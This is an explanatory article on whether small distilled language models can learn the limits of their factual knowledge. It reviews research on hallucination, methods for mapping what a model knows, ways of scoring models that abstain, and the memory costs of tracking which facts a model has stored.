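# Can small distilled models learn where their own knowledge ends?

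## What the question asks and why the answer is not obvious

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots and AI search tools run on language models. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so developers also make small ones, with perhaps one to eight billion adjustable numbers, that run on a laptop or phone. Small models store fewer facts than large ones. This defect is tolerable if a model can recognise which facts it lacks, since it can then decline to answer or look the answer up instead of probably stating something false.

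Many small models learn by imitating a larger model that knows more than they do. It is an open question whether these small models can tell where their own knowledge ends, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

### How a language model stores facts

The pieces of text, usually called tokens, are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as the four tokens D/EEP/SEE/K. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities it has computed, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

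Training sets the adjustable numbers in that calculation, which are called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Later stages, called post-training, turn this text-completer into a model that answers questions.

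Nobody enters facts by hand at any point. They get in because they improve prediction: a model that has stored the capital of France will do better on sentences that mention it. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offers a picture of where they go. A transformer, the standard design for language models, consists of stacked layers, and about half of the machinery in each is a feed-forward layer that computes

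FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. Each row of K is a pattern (a key) that the layer compares with x, and the corresponding row of V (a value) is what the layer adds to the running calculation when that pattern matches. The function f suppresses weak matches. A smaller model has fewer or shorter rows, so it has less room to store facts, although equating one row with one fact would oversimplify.

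Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked how models store facts during training. They invented a population of people, gave each a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthdate and an employer, and trained models on short biographies of them. The default model had only 44 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables. They tested it on wordings it had not seen for that person, so that a memorised sentence would not count as knowledge. The models first learned which values are common in general. Progress then stalled, for longer when there were more people, before the models began to connect particular people with particular values. During the stall, a model could produce a well-formed birthdate for anybody, but the date carried no information about the person.

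Researchers call plausible but false statements like these hallucinations. In the same experiment, the models began to hallucinate confidently at the same time as they acquired real knowledge. For people absent from the training data, they gave wrong values with too much confidence. They were still less confident overall than they were for people they had seen, and a model might use that difference to tell the two cases apart.

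Models are more likely to get a fact right if it occurs often in the training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the 2025 paper, contrasts country capitals with the birthdays of obscure people. Capitals appear many times and models rarely get them wrong, whereas an obscure person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. In the paper's idealised setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

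### How developers make a small model

The simplest way to make a small model is to train it from scratch on ordinary text. OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B, two open models with about a billion parameters each, were trained this way, according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026).

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, using a larger one, the teacher. The student may train on text the teacher wrote or on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information. If a sentence stops just before a birthdate, the teacher's text supplies one date, while its probabilities also show how strongly it favours that date over the others. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Google trained Gemma-2 2B on a larger teacher's predictions.

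Pruning starts from a finished large model and removes parts of it, from single weights up to whole layers. Developers usually distil afterwards to repair the damage, as Meta did for the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a cascade in which developers prune Mistral Small 3.1, distil, prune the result further and distil again, with the original model as teacher throughout. Developers use this approach because it saves computation. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a pruned and distilled model of 1.8 billion parameters beat one of the same size trained from scratch on most benchmarks, with roughly four and a half times less computation.

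Quantization keeps every parameter but stores it less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. At 4 bits, the weights of a model with two billion parameters shrink from about 4 gigabytes to 1. In tests on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) found that 8-bit storage alone saved 40–45% of memory and reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the model's confidence was preserved equally well. Developers also combine these steps, so a "distilled" model has often been pruned and quantized too.

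### Knowing a fact and knowing that one lacks it

A large model might have stored the fact that Hertha Ayrton, a British engineer who studied the electric arc, was born on 28 April 1854. A small model distilled from it might keep only the fact that she was a Victorian engineer. If asked for her date of birth, the large model should give it, while the small one should say it doesn't know or run a search.

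If the small model answers "12 June 1861", it fails at both factual recall and boundary awareness. Factual recall is producing a fact from its own parameters, and the small model was expected to fail at that. Boundary awareness is telling whether a question falls inside the model's knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer reliably and what it can't. A large model that could recall the date but still declined to answer would have recall without boundary awareness. The two abilities are therefore separate, and a small model could in principle be worse than its teacher at recall and just as good at boundary awareness. The example also shows a problem with training the small model to imitate its teacher. The right behaviour differs between the two models, and the teacher can only demonstrate its own.

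Whether a model answers reliably can depend on how the question is worded. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes knowledge a model can produce under at least one wording of a question from knowledge it produces under every wording tested. A small model may give Ayrton's birthdate when the question describes her as an engineer but not otherwise.

Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge, whereas a policy refusal is declining because the developer forbids that kind of answer. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, may well have learned the chemistry. The two can look alike, so anyone who counts "I can't help with that" as an admission of ignorance will overestimate how well a cautious model recognizes what it doesn't know.

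### Three parts that can fail separately

Boundary awareness begins with an internal signal, a difference in the model's computation between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. The signal may appear in the output probabilities. For example, a model without Ayrton's birthdate might spread its probability over hundreds of dates. The signal may also appear in the activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers pass along, where researchers look for it by training a small classifier called a probe. Output probabilities and probes can give different estimates. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) found that a model's output probabilities on multiple-choice algebra problems implied 74.5% confidence, while it got 44.7% right. A probe on the same model's activations chose answers with 52% confidence and got 50.3% right. These problems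 tested reasoning rather than factual knowledge, but the example shows that a model can contain a usable estimate that its outputs don't reflect.

The second part is stated confidence, such as the "I'm 90% sure" that a model writes beside its answer. A model can learn these phrases from the way confident people write, and next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that they match the internal signal.

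Then the model has to act, by abstaining or by looking the answer up. Even a large model can fail to do this. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, to give a co-author's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, even though the disagreement among them was good evidence that it had not stored the right one.

To act well, a model also needs a confidence threshold for answering, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues propose giving one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. With t at 0.9, an error loses nine points, and the model should say "I don't know" unless it is more than 90%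 likely to be right. A model could have an excellent internal signal and still score badly under this rule if training had taught it to answer every question.

### The case for optimism

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the 2025 paper, argues that knowing one's limits can be easier for a small model, even though a model too small to hold the facts might also seem too small to keep track of which facts it holds. For example, a model that knows no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that knows some has to work out how far to trust its answer. The post adds that calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, takes much less computation than accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right.

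The paper supports this with a mathematical analysis of an idealised model. It measures miscalibration as δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where p is the true distribution of text, p̂ is the model's, and A is the set of statements to which the model gives more than a certain cutoff probability. When δ is zero, the model produces statements in A exactly as often as they occur in real text. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability achieves this without any knowledge of the language, because no statement exceeds the cutoff and so A is empty. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, an efficient procedure can produce a perfectly calibrated model in this sense.

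It is less clear how much that should reassure someone building small models. The calibrated model in the proof still hallucinates, at a rate close to the share of facts that appeared once in its training data. It is like a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning, which is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Boundary awareness also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The 2026 version calls δ a weak form of calibration and notes that a finished model that avoids hallucination should do poorly on it.

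The Māori example is also easier than most cases, because the language of the question shows that it requires Māori. A question about Ayrton's birthday looks just like one about Einstein's, even if the model knows only one of the answers. Because a distilled student has patchy general knowledge, it is closer to the model that knows some Māori than to the one that knows none. A modest version of the optimistic hypothesis is still plausible. Judging whether an answer is right may take far less capacity than storing the missing answers, so a small model might learn to do it well.

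### The worry about imitation

The opposing hypothesis concerns what a student picks up from its teacher. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an Alignment Forum post about training a model to reproduce expert demonstrations, gives an early general version. An expert who knows more than the model asks fewer questions than the model should. The model learns to ask as rarely as the expert does, so it guesses what it doesn't know and then treats its guesses as observations.

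Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applied similar reasoning to distillation, building on a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. If the student already knows a fact, training on the teacher's answer reinforces the habit of answering from what it knows. If it doesn't, the training either adds one isolated fact or, where the lesson generalises, teaches the student to make things up. Goldberg added a converse error: the student may learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because the teacher could not. For a student much smaller than its teacher, learning to make things up looks like the bigger danger. The teacher's answer on Ayrton is a bare date, and the student can learn from it to answer birthday questions with bare dates.

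One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained on demonstrations hallucinated less than models that went on to reinforcement learning, the remedy Goldberg favoured. Another argued that updating all the student's weights might teach it the fact. Zucchet and colleagues give some reason to doubt the second objection. When they trained their models further on information about new people, the early steps erased much of what the models already knew and added very little new knowledge.

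Other work describes the same pattern. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its fluent, confident style, but their factual accuracy stayed weak. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a student model that picks up its teacher's certainty without having the teacher's evidence, though the teacher in that study is the same model given extra information, not a larger model.

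The two hypotheses can both be true, because the optimistic one is mostly about whether a small model can have a good internal signal, while the worry is mostly about how distillation changes what the model says and does. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) as "largely untested". Faithful transfer would also be a problem, because a student could copy a well-calibrated teacher's 95% confidence about Ayrton's birthdate without learning the date, and would then be overconfident.

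## Mapping what a small model knows

Before judging whether a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, a developer has to find out what it knows. Developers usually ask the model a large set of questions, without giving it any documents to read, and label each question by how reliably the model answers it. The resulting map of the knowledge boundary applies only to the model tested, so a student model needs its own.

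### Labelling the questions

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced the scheme that later maps adapt. They asked each question under ten prompts. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer, where the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, where it picks tokens partly at random. A fact was HighlyKnown if every greedy answer was right, MaybeKnown if only some were, WeaklyKnown if only sampled answers were right, and Unknown if no answer was right.

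Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reduce this procedure to eight sampled answers and three labels in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. Their study is the largest multi-model map so far, and it shows what each step involves.

Mapping what a model knows starts with collecting questions whose answers have been checked. Aijaz and colleagues took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, mostly about Arab culture, and had the language model GLM-5.2 write one question about each fact in Arabic and another in English. Each fact came with a supporting sentence, and a model acting as judge checked the fact against it. They did not test GLM-5.2 itself, because a model might do unusually well on questions it had written. In a later audit of 1,500 answers, the supporting sentence contradicted none of them, but in 12% of cases it didn't fully establish the answer.

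Next, the model answers each question several times, because disagreement among its answers is a sign of guessing. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) instead grade a single greedy answer as right or wrong. This takes little compute and gives the same result on every run, and they describe it as a heuristic. It can't distinguish a fact the model reliably gets right from one it would get right half the time.

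A program grades each answer by comparing it with a list of acceptable ones, which has to include aliases such as other spellings, translations and date formats. In a pilot with 200 English questions, Aijaz and colleagues counted 6 known facts when they graded against the original Arabic answers alone, and 30 after adding aliases. Missing aliases make a model appear to know less than it does, and a developer who then trained it to abstain on its "unknown" questions would teach it to withhold correct answers. The grader also needs rules against false credit. Theirs gave no credit if the answer hedged, even if it included the right name, or if the question already contained the answer. It still disagreed with a more flexible judge model on 4.6% to 13.4% of answers, depending on the model tested, mostly because it rejected answers that the judge accepted.

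The last step is to label each question as known if at least 75% of the model's answers are right, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. With eight usable answers, a known question has six or more right, a weak one has two to five, and an unknown one has one or none. For example, if a model correctly gives Ayrton's birthdate as 28 April 1854 in seven of eight answers, the question is known.

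The weak label can be unreliable when a question has few plausible answers, because the model may guess correctly by luck. A model that guesses among four likely answers, for example, will be right a quarter of the time. Questions about birthdates and personal names are therefore better for mapping what a model knows than yes-or-no questions.

### How much a small model knows depends on what one asks

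Gekhman and colleagues classified 36% of the facts in EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and works, as unknown to the model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) used the same four categories of knowledge in another experiment and classified 15.8% of facts as unknown and 46.6% as highly known.

What a model knows also depends on its size. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on six kinds of fact. Accuracy in Pythia, a family of open research models, rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it rose from 28% at 0.6 billion to 64% at 14 billion. But models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more right on world capitals and official languages. A developer who tested a small model only on capitals would conclude that it had hardly any gaps.

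Models of the same size score lower on harder questions. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) used questions from two standard sets, one of which requires combining several facts. A model with 360 million parameters answered 1.3% correctly, compared with 9.0% for 1.5 billion parameters, 13.6% for 3 billion and 18.5% for 7 billion. These figures probably underestimate the models' knowledge, because Pandey took one answer per question, required an exact match and ran the models at 4 bits. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2.2% for the 1B model and only 10.0% for the 27B one.

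Aijaz and colleagues built a corpus at the obscure end of this range and tested five open models on it: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B. The share of unknown questions ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even among the tenth of facts with the most-read Wikipedia pages, at least 58% were unknown to each model. A general assistant will face easier questions than these, so its developer should expect a smaller unknown share and measure it on questions like those its users ask.

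Aijaz and colleagues offer some evidence that the models had stored few of the unknown facts. For 91–98% of these facts, none of the eight answers was right. They also let Gemma-4-12B write out its reasoning before answering, which raised its known share from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. With gpt-oss-120B, about twenty times as much reasoning added 4.6 percentage points in Arabic. Most of the unknown facts stayed unknown, but reasoning recovered some, so a map made without reasoning doesn't quite fit a model that will run with it.

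### Comparing two maps

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz and colleagues measured how far the models' maps overlap using the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For models from different families, the index was 0.75–0.91 for the sets of unknown facts and only 0.16–0.61 for the sets of known facts.

Much of that contrast would arise by chance between any two models that fail most questions. Suppose two unrelated models each fail 900 of 1,000 questions at random. On average, both will fail 810 and at least one will fail 990, so their unknown sets overlap at 0.82. Their known sets will share 10 questions out of 190, an overlap of 0.05. Two unrelated models would therefore seem to have much more in common in what they don't know than in what they know. Aijaz and colleagues calculated the chance overlap for each pair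 of models. The unknown sets overlapped 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as chance predicts, and the known sets in Arabic overlapped 5 to 12 times as much. Relative to chance, the models have more in common in what they know than in what they don't.

The raw overlap still gives a reasonable first map of what a new model knows. One model's unknown questions predict another's with 76–99% accuracy, which is 4 to 22 percentage points better than calling every question unknown. Most of this accuracy, however, comes from how hard the questions are.

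The same problem arises when checking a quick labelling method against a careful one. If the careful method labels 90% of the questions unknown, a program that labels every question unknown agrees with it 90% of the time but finds none of the facts the model knows. Agreement figures are therefore of little use unless they are reported separately for the unknown questions and for the rest.

Of the pairs in the study, the two Gemma models come closest to a teacher and student. Of the facts unknown to the 31B model, 98% were also unknown to the 12B model, compared with roughly 88% of all facts. The smaller model's knowledge therefore lies mostly, but not entirely, inside the larger one's. The known sets overlapped at 0.40 in Arabic and 0.50 in English. Given the sizes of the sets, this implies that about 85% of the facts known to the 12B model in Arabic, and about 90% in English, were also known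 to the 31B model. Some of the remainder is noise, because only 93.3% of the 12B model's known labels stayed the same when Aijaz and colleagues repeated the test.

The other direction matters more for distillation. By the same arithmetic, the 12B model reliably knew only about 43% of what the 31B model knew in Arabic and 53% in English. If it learned to answer whenever the 31B model answers reliably, around half of those answers would be about facts it can't reliably recall.

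*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well 38 models recall scholarly references and found that recall depends on both model size and how often a topic appears in the training data. Larger models mainly gained on rarer topics, while recall on common ones was already close to its ceiling. This is a reason to expect nesting, since a smaller model should lose the rare facts first and keep the common ones.

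Aijaz and colleagues compared finished models rather than a teacher and its student, and nothing indicates that the 12B Gemma learned from the 31B. Google DeepMind trained every Gemma 3 model by distillation, and its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pretraining method, so the 12B and the 31B may both have learned from the same larger model. Models with a common teacher could share more knowledge than unrelated models do, or share different knowledge than a teacher and its student would.

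### How many answers are enough

Eight answers per question may be more than a developer needs. Aijaz and colleagues relabelled the questions using random subsets of the eight answers and compared these labels with the ones based on all eight. The table shows how often the labels agreed and how many node-hours the full eight-answer map took, where a node is a machine with eight H100 processors.

| Model | Unknown questions, 1 sample | Known or weak, 1 sample | Known or weak, 4 samples | Node-hours for 8 samples |
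|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 57% | 88% | about 7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.7% | 67% | 91% | about 39 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.7% | 79% | 94% | about 84 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 98.9% | 61% | 89% | 250–350 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 99.0% | 63% | 89% | 250–350 |

Overall agreement with one sample was 88–96%, but it was lower in the third column. This is partly because a single answer is either 100% or 0% right, so one sample can never produce the label "weak". With four samples, agreement on these questions rose to 88–94%. The "weak" label remains unstable even with eight samples. When Aijaz and colleagues repeated the whole test on Gemma-4-12B, 98.9% of "unknown" labels came out the same, but only 59.6% of "weak" labels did.

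Finding the unknown questions is much easier. When a single sampled answer was wrong, the question was also unknown on the full map 91–97% of the time, while calling every question unknown would have been right 71–88% of the time. Aijaz and colleagues therefore suggest sampling one answer to every question, and more only where the first was right. This reduces the compute for Gemma-4-12B from about 39 node-hours to about 7, and for the two models that reason before answering, it reduces compute by a factor of two to three. A probe on the model's activations could replace even the first sample.

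Few developers of small models will need these savings. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.58 million questions eight times each in about 7 node-hours. At that rate, a single H100 can get through 10,000 questions in about 20 minutes, so a developer can sample every question eight times and get better labels.

### Whether the model admits what the map shows

A map of what a model knows can be used to check whether the model admits ignorance on the right questions. In the Arabic and English maps, how often models did this depended heavily on the language. Llama-3.1-8B hedged, with phrases such as "I don't know", on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic and 5.0% of those it didn't know in English. The other models also hedged more in Arabic. Qwen3.6-35B hedged on 70.1% in Arabic and 21.4% in English, gpt-oss-120B on 15.7% and 9.6%, and Gemma-4-12B on 5.5% and 0.1%. These rates count a fact if at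 least one of the eight answers hedged, so the rates per answer are lower.

All these figures concern questions that the models couldn't reliably answer, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap between languages. Whatever the models learned in training about when to admit ignorance didn't carry over evenly from one language to the other. A developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B only in Arabic would greatly overestimate how often it admits ignorance in English.

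### Scoring a model that may decline to answer

Accuracy alone is not enough to describe the performance of a model that can abstain. Suppose a teacher and its student are given the same 1,000 questions. The teacher answers all of them and gets 600 right. The student answers 220, gets 180 right, and responds "I don't know" to the other 780.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 180 |
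| Wrong | 400 | 40 |
| Abstained | 0 | 780 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 60% | 18% |
| Coverage (answered ÷ all questions) | 100% | 22% |
| Selective risk (wrong ÷ answered) | 40% | 18.2% |

The student answers far fewer questions correctly than the teacher, but the answers it gives are more likely to be right. Which model is preferable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with one point lost per error, the teacher scores 600 − 400 = 200 and the student 180 − 40 = 140. With nine points lost per error, the teacher scores −3,000 and the student −180, both lower than the zero that a model would score by never answering.

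The table doesn't show that the student has better boundary awareness, because the teacher never tried to abstain. If the teacher answered only the 220 questions on which it was most confident, it might get nearly all of them right. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) warns against comparing models at different coverages for this reason, and recommends comparing selective risk at the same coverage. To do this, one varies the confidence threshold for answering and plots each model's selective risk against its coverage. The area under that curve summarizes selective risk across all levels of coverage, and a smaller area is better.

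In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to decide which of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to release. They compared it with a filter based on the model's own confidence, using trivia questions from TriviaQA. Coverage, the share of questions answered, rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while selective risk, the share of released answers that were wrong, fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Extra caution alone can't explain the lower error rate, because the component also released more answers.

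Coverage and selective risk describe decisions. Two other scores describe the confidence behind them, and ten answers are enough to show how each works.

| Confidence | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer at 95% ranks above all four wrong ones, so it scores 4. The one at 90% ranks above three and ties with the fourth, so it scores 3.5. Those at 85% and 80% score 3 each, the one at 65% scores 2, and the one at 50% scores 0. The total is 15.5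 out of 24, so the AUROC is 0.65, somewhat better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

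With one bin for confidence of 80% and above and another for everything below, the upper five answers have an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 8 points. The lower five have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 40%, a gap of 20 points. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 14%. The result depends on the choice of bins, and ten answers are far too few for a real test.

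The two scores can change independently. If we subtract 8 points from each confidence in the upper bin and 20 from each in the lower one, and move the boundary between the bins down to 60% so that each keeps the same five answers, the ECE drops to zero. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers doesn't change. If we instead give all ten answers a confidence of 60%, like the forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every morning, the ECE is again zero because 60% of the answers are right, but the AUROC falls to 0.5.

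This happens with real models too. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of computing confidence for Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on TriviaQA. One method had a nearly perfect ECE of 0.3%, but its AUROC of 0.487 was slightly worse than chance. Another had a worse ECE of 5.4% but a better AUROC of 0.649, so it would be the better choice for deciding which questions the model should abstain on. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a paper on medical image classification, notes that researchers tend to report one kind of score without the other.

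### What answering inside the boundary could gain

Aijaz and colleagues used their stored answers to simulate a system that replies only to questions inside the model's boundary. For each question, they drew one of Gemma-4-12B's eight answers as a test. If it was right, they drew another as the reply, and if it was wrong, the system abstained. Without the test, the model got 8.5% of the Arabic questions right and 90.3% wrong. With it, the system got 6.9% right and 1.6% wrong, and abstained on 91.5%. The results in English were similar.

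Wrong answers became 56 times rarer, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the model abstaining more often, as coverage fell from 99% to 8.5%. Selective risk, the share of given answers that were wrong, fell roughly fivefold, from about 91% to 19%. When the system looked up the answer instead of abstaining, accuracy reached 87.3%, assuming that every search found the right sentence and that the model always answered correctly when that sentence was sufficient.

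The simulation also relies on an answer key, which no live system has, to check the test answer and decide whether to reply. Its results are therefore best read as a rough guide to how much good boundary awareness would help on questions this obscure. To get the same benefit on a new question, a model would need another way to tell whether its answer is right.

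## What shrinking a model removes and what it leaves

Without an answer key, a model can judge its answers only from what its parameters hold, and a smaller model has fewer parameters. Facts and a record of which facts the model has both take up memory. Compression can damage either, and common tests miss some of the damage.

### How many facts fit

Picking one answer out of m equally likely ones takes log₂ m bits of information. A day and month of birth therefore takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and a full birth date within a 200-year range takes about 16.

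Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this measure to find out how much a model can store. They invented up to 10 million people and gave each a gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, which together come to 47.6 bits per person. They then trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on short biographies of these people, and used the models' errors to calculate how many bits the parameters must contain. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, storage peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's depth or width. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak was about 1 bit. If the wording of the biographies varied, the models could answer questions about the facts as well as recite the sentences.

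Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models helped compress those strings. This figure counts everything a model memorizes, including anything it couldn't use to answer a question, so 2 bits is the better guide for facts.

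The table uses these rates to estimate how many invented people a model could store with all six attributes, not counting the memory needed for their names. These figures are extrapolations because neither group measured the capacity of a model this large.

| Storage rate | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 bits per parameter (random strings) | 76 million people | 5.3 billion people |
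| 2 bits (facts seen 1,000 times) | 42 million | 2.9 billion |
| 1 bit (facts seen 100 times) | 21 million | 1.5 billion |

Real models are unlikely to come close to this. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. That would leave the smaller model in the table with room for facts about roughly 1 million people. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web page carries its site's name, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Models also need parameters for grammar and reasoning. These limits help explain why the 1B version of Gemma 3 did so poorly on SimpleQA.

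Better training methods don't seem to help small models hold much more factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on about 1,300 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the year in which a museum opened. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. Among 100 models with known release dates, models of the same size scored only 0.13 percentage points higher for each month later they were released, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, according to an earlier estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks halves every three and a half months. Li calculates that if facts followed the same trend, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

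So next year's 1B model will probably reason better than this year's but may not store more facts. How aware it can be of the limits of its knowledge depends on whether that awareness is more like a skill, which a model can learn with fewer parameters, or more like a long list of facts.

### What boundary awareness costs in memory

Suppose first that it is a list. Computer scientists have long studied how a program can check whether an item is on a list when it has too little memory to store the list. The best-known solution, a Bloom filter, accepts every item on the list but also wrongly accepts a small share ε of other items. Any method that does this needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per item on the list.

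The formula comes from a counting argument. If a random rule accepts a share ε of all possible items, the probability that it accepts all n items on the list is εⁿ, so finding a rule that does takes about 1/εⁿ tries. Recording which rule worked takes log₂(1/εⁿ) = n·log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 4.3 bits per item if ε is 5% and 6.6 if it is 1%.

Guo and Li (2026) apply this theory to language models in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. Their items are claims, such as "Ayrton was born on 28 April", and the list contains the true ones. A hallucination is a false claim that the model accepts or gives high confidence. They prove that the memory bound holds when true claims are a tiny share of all plausible claims and follow no pattern.

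For boundary awareness, the items should be questions rather than claims. If a model wrongly accepted 5% of false claims about birthdays, it would accept about 18 of the 364 wrong dates for each person. With questions, the same error rate means the model attempts 5% of those it can't answer, which is much more useful.

The same counting argument gives the number of bits a model needs to store a birthday along with a record that it is stored. A rule that answers a random fraction ε of questions, picking each date at random, gives the right date for a particular person with probability ε/365. The model therefore needs log₂(365/ε) bits per birthday. When ε is 5%, that is 8.5 bits for the date plus 4.3 for the record. With a fixed amount of memory, a model that also kept track of which birthdays it had stored would have room for about a third fewer of them.

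Recording which facts a model has takes less storage when it has all or none of the facts in a group. If a model had either all six attributes of each invented person or none, a single 4.3-bit record per person would cover 47.6 bits of facts, adding only 9%. But a shrunken model may well have lost some facts about a person and kept others, like the student that retains Ayrton's profession but not her date of birth.

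It is also cheaper if the model may sometimes abstain when it does know the answer. If it wrongly rejects a share m of the items it has stored, Guo and Li's result gives a minimum of

(1 − m)·log₂((1 − m)/ε) + m·log₂(m/(1 − ε)) bits per item.

When the false acceptance rate ε is 5%, rejecting 20% of stored items reduces the memory needed from 4.3 bits per item to 2.75. A developer can therefore save memory by letting the model abstain unnecessarily more often. In this idealized setting, eliminating false acceptances entirely would take unlimited memory unless the model rejected everything.

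A model short of memory can be as confident in some false claims as in true ones, so no confidence threshold can separate them. Guo and Li show this for a model that learns to estimate the probability that a claim is true, under a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the model uses its limited memory as well as possible, it gives all true claims the same high confidence. With b bits per fact, it also gives that confidence to a share 2⁻ᵇ of false claims, which is a quarter of them at 2 bits per fact.

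Guo and Li's experiments roughly match this prediction. They trained tiny transformers to distinguish 15,145 random strings of letters from all others, and the models gave some unlisted strings as much confidence as the listed ones. One of these models needed about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B to recognize 10,000 identification numbers or book numbers, the excess was 14–22%. The model's existing knowledge of what book numbers look like made no measurable difference. These results support the theoretical limit. But both experiments trained models specifically to recognize items on a list, which ordinary pretraining doesn't do, so they don't show how close a typical chatbot comes to the limit.

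### When the boundary follows a pattern

This assumes that a model's knowledge is an arbitrary list. If a small model kept the facts about famous people and lost the rest, it could use fame to predict what it knows, and one rule would replace millions of list entries. The study of scholarly references found better recall on common topics, which suggests that such a pattern exists, although it can't settle every case.

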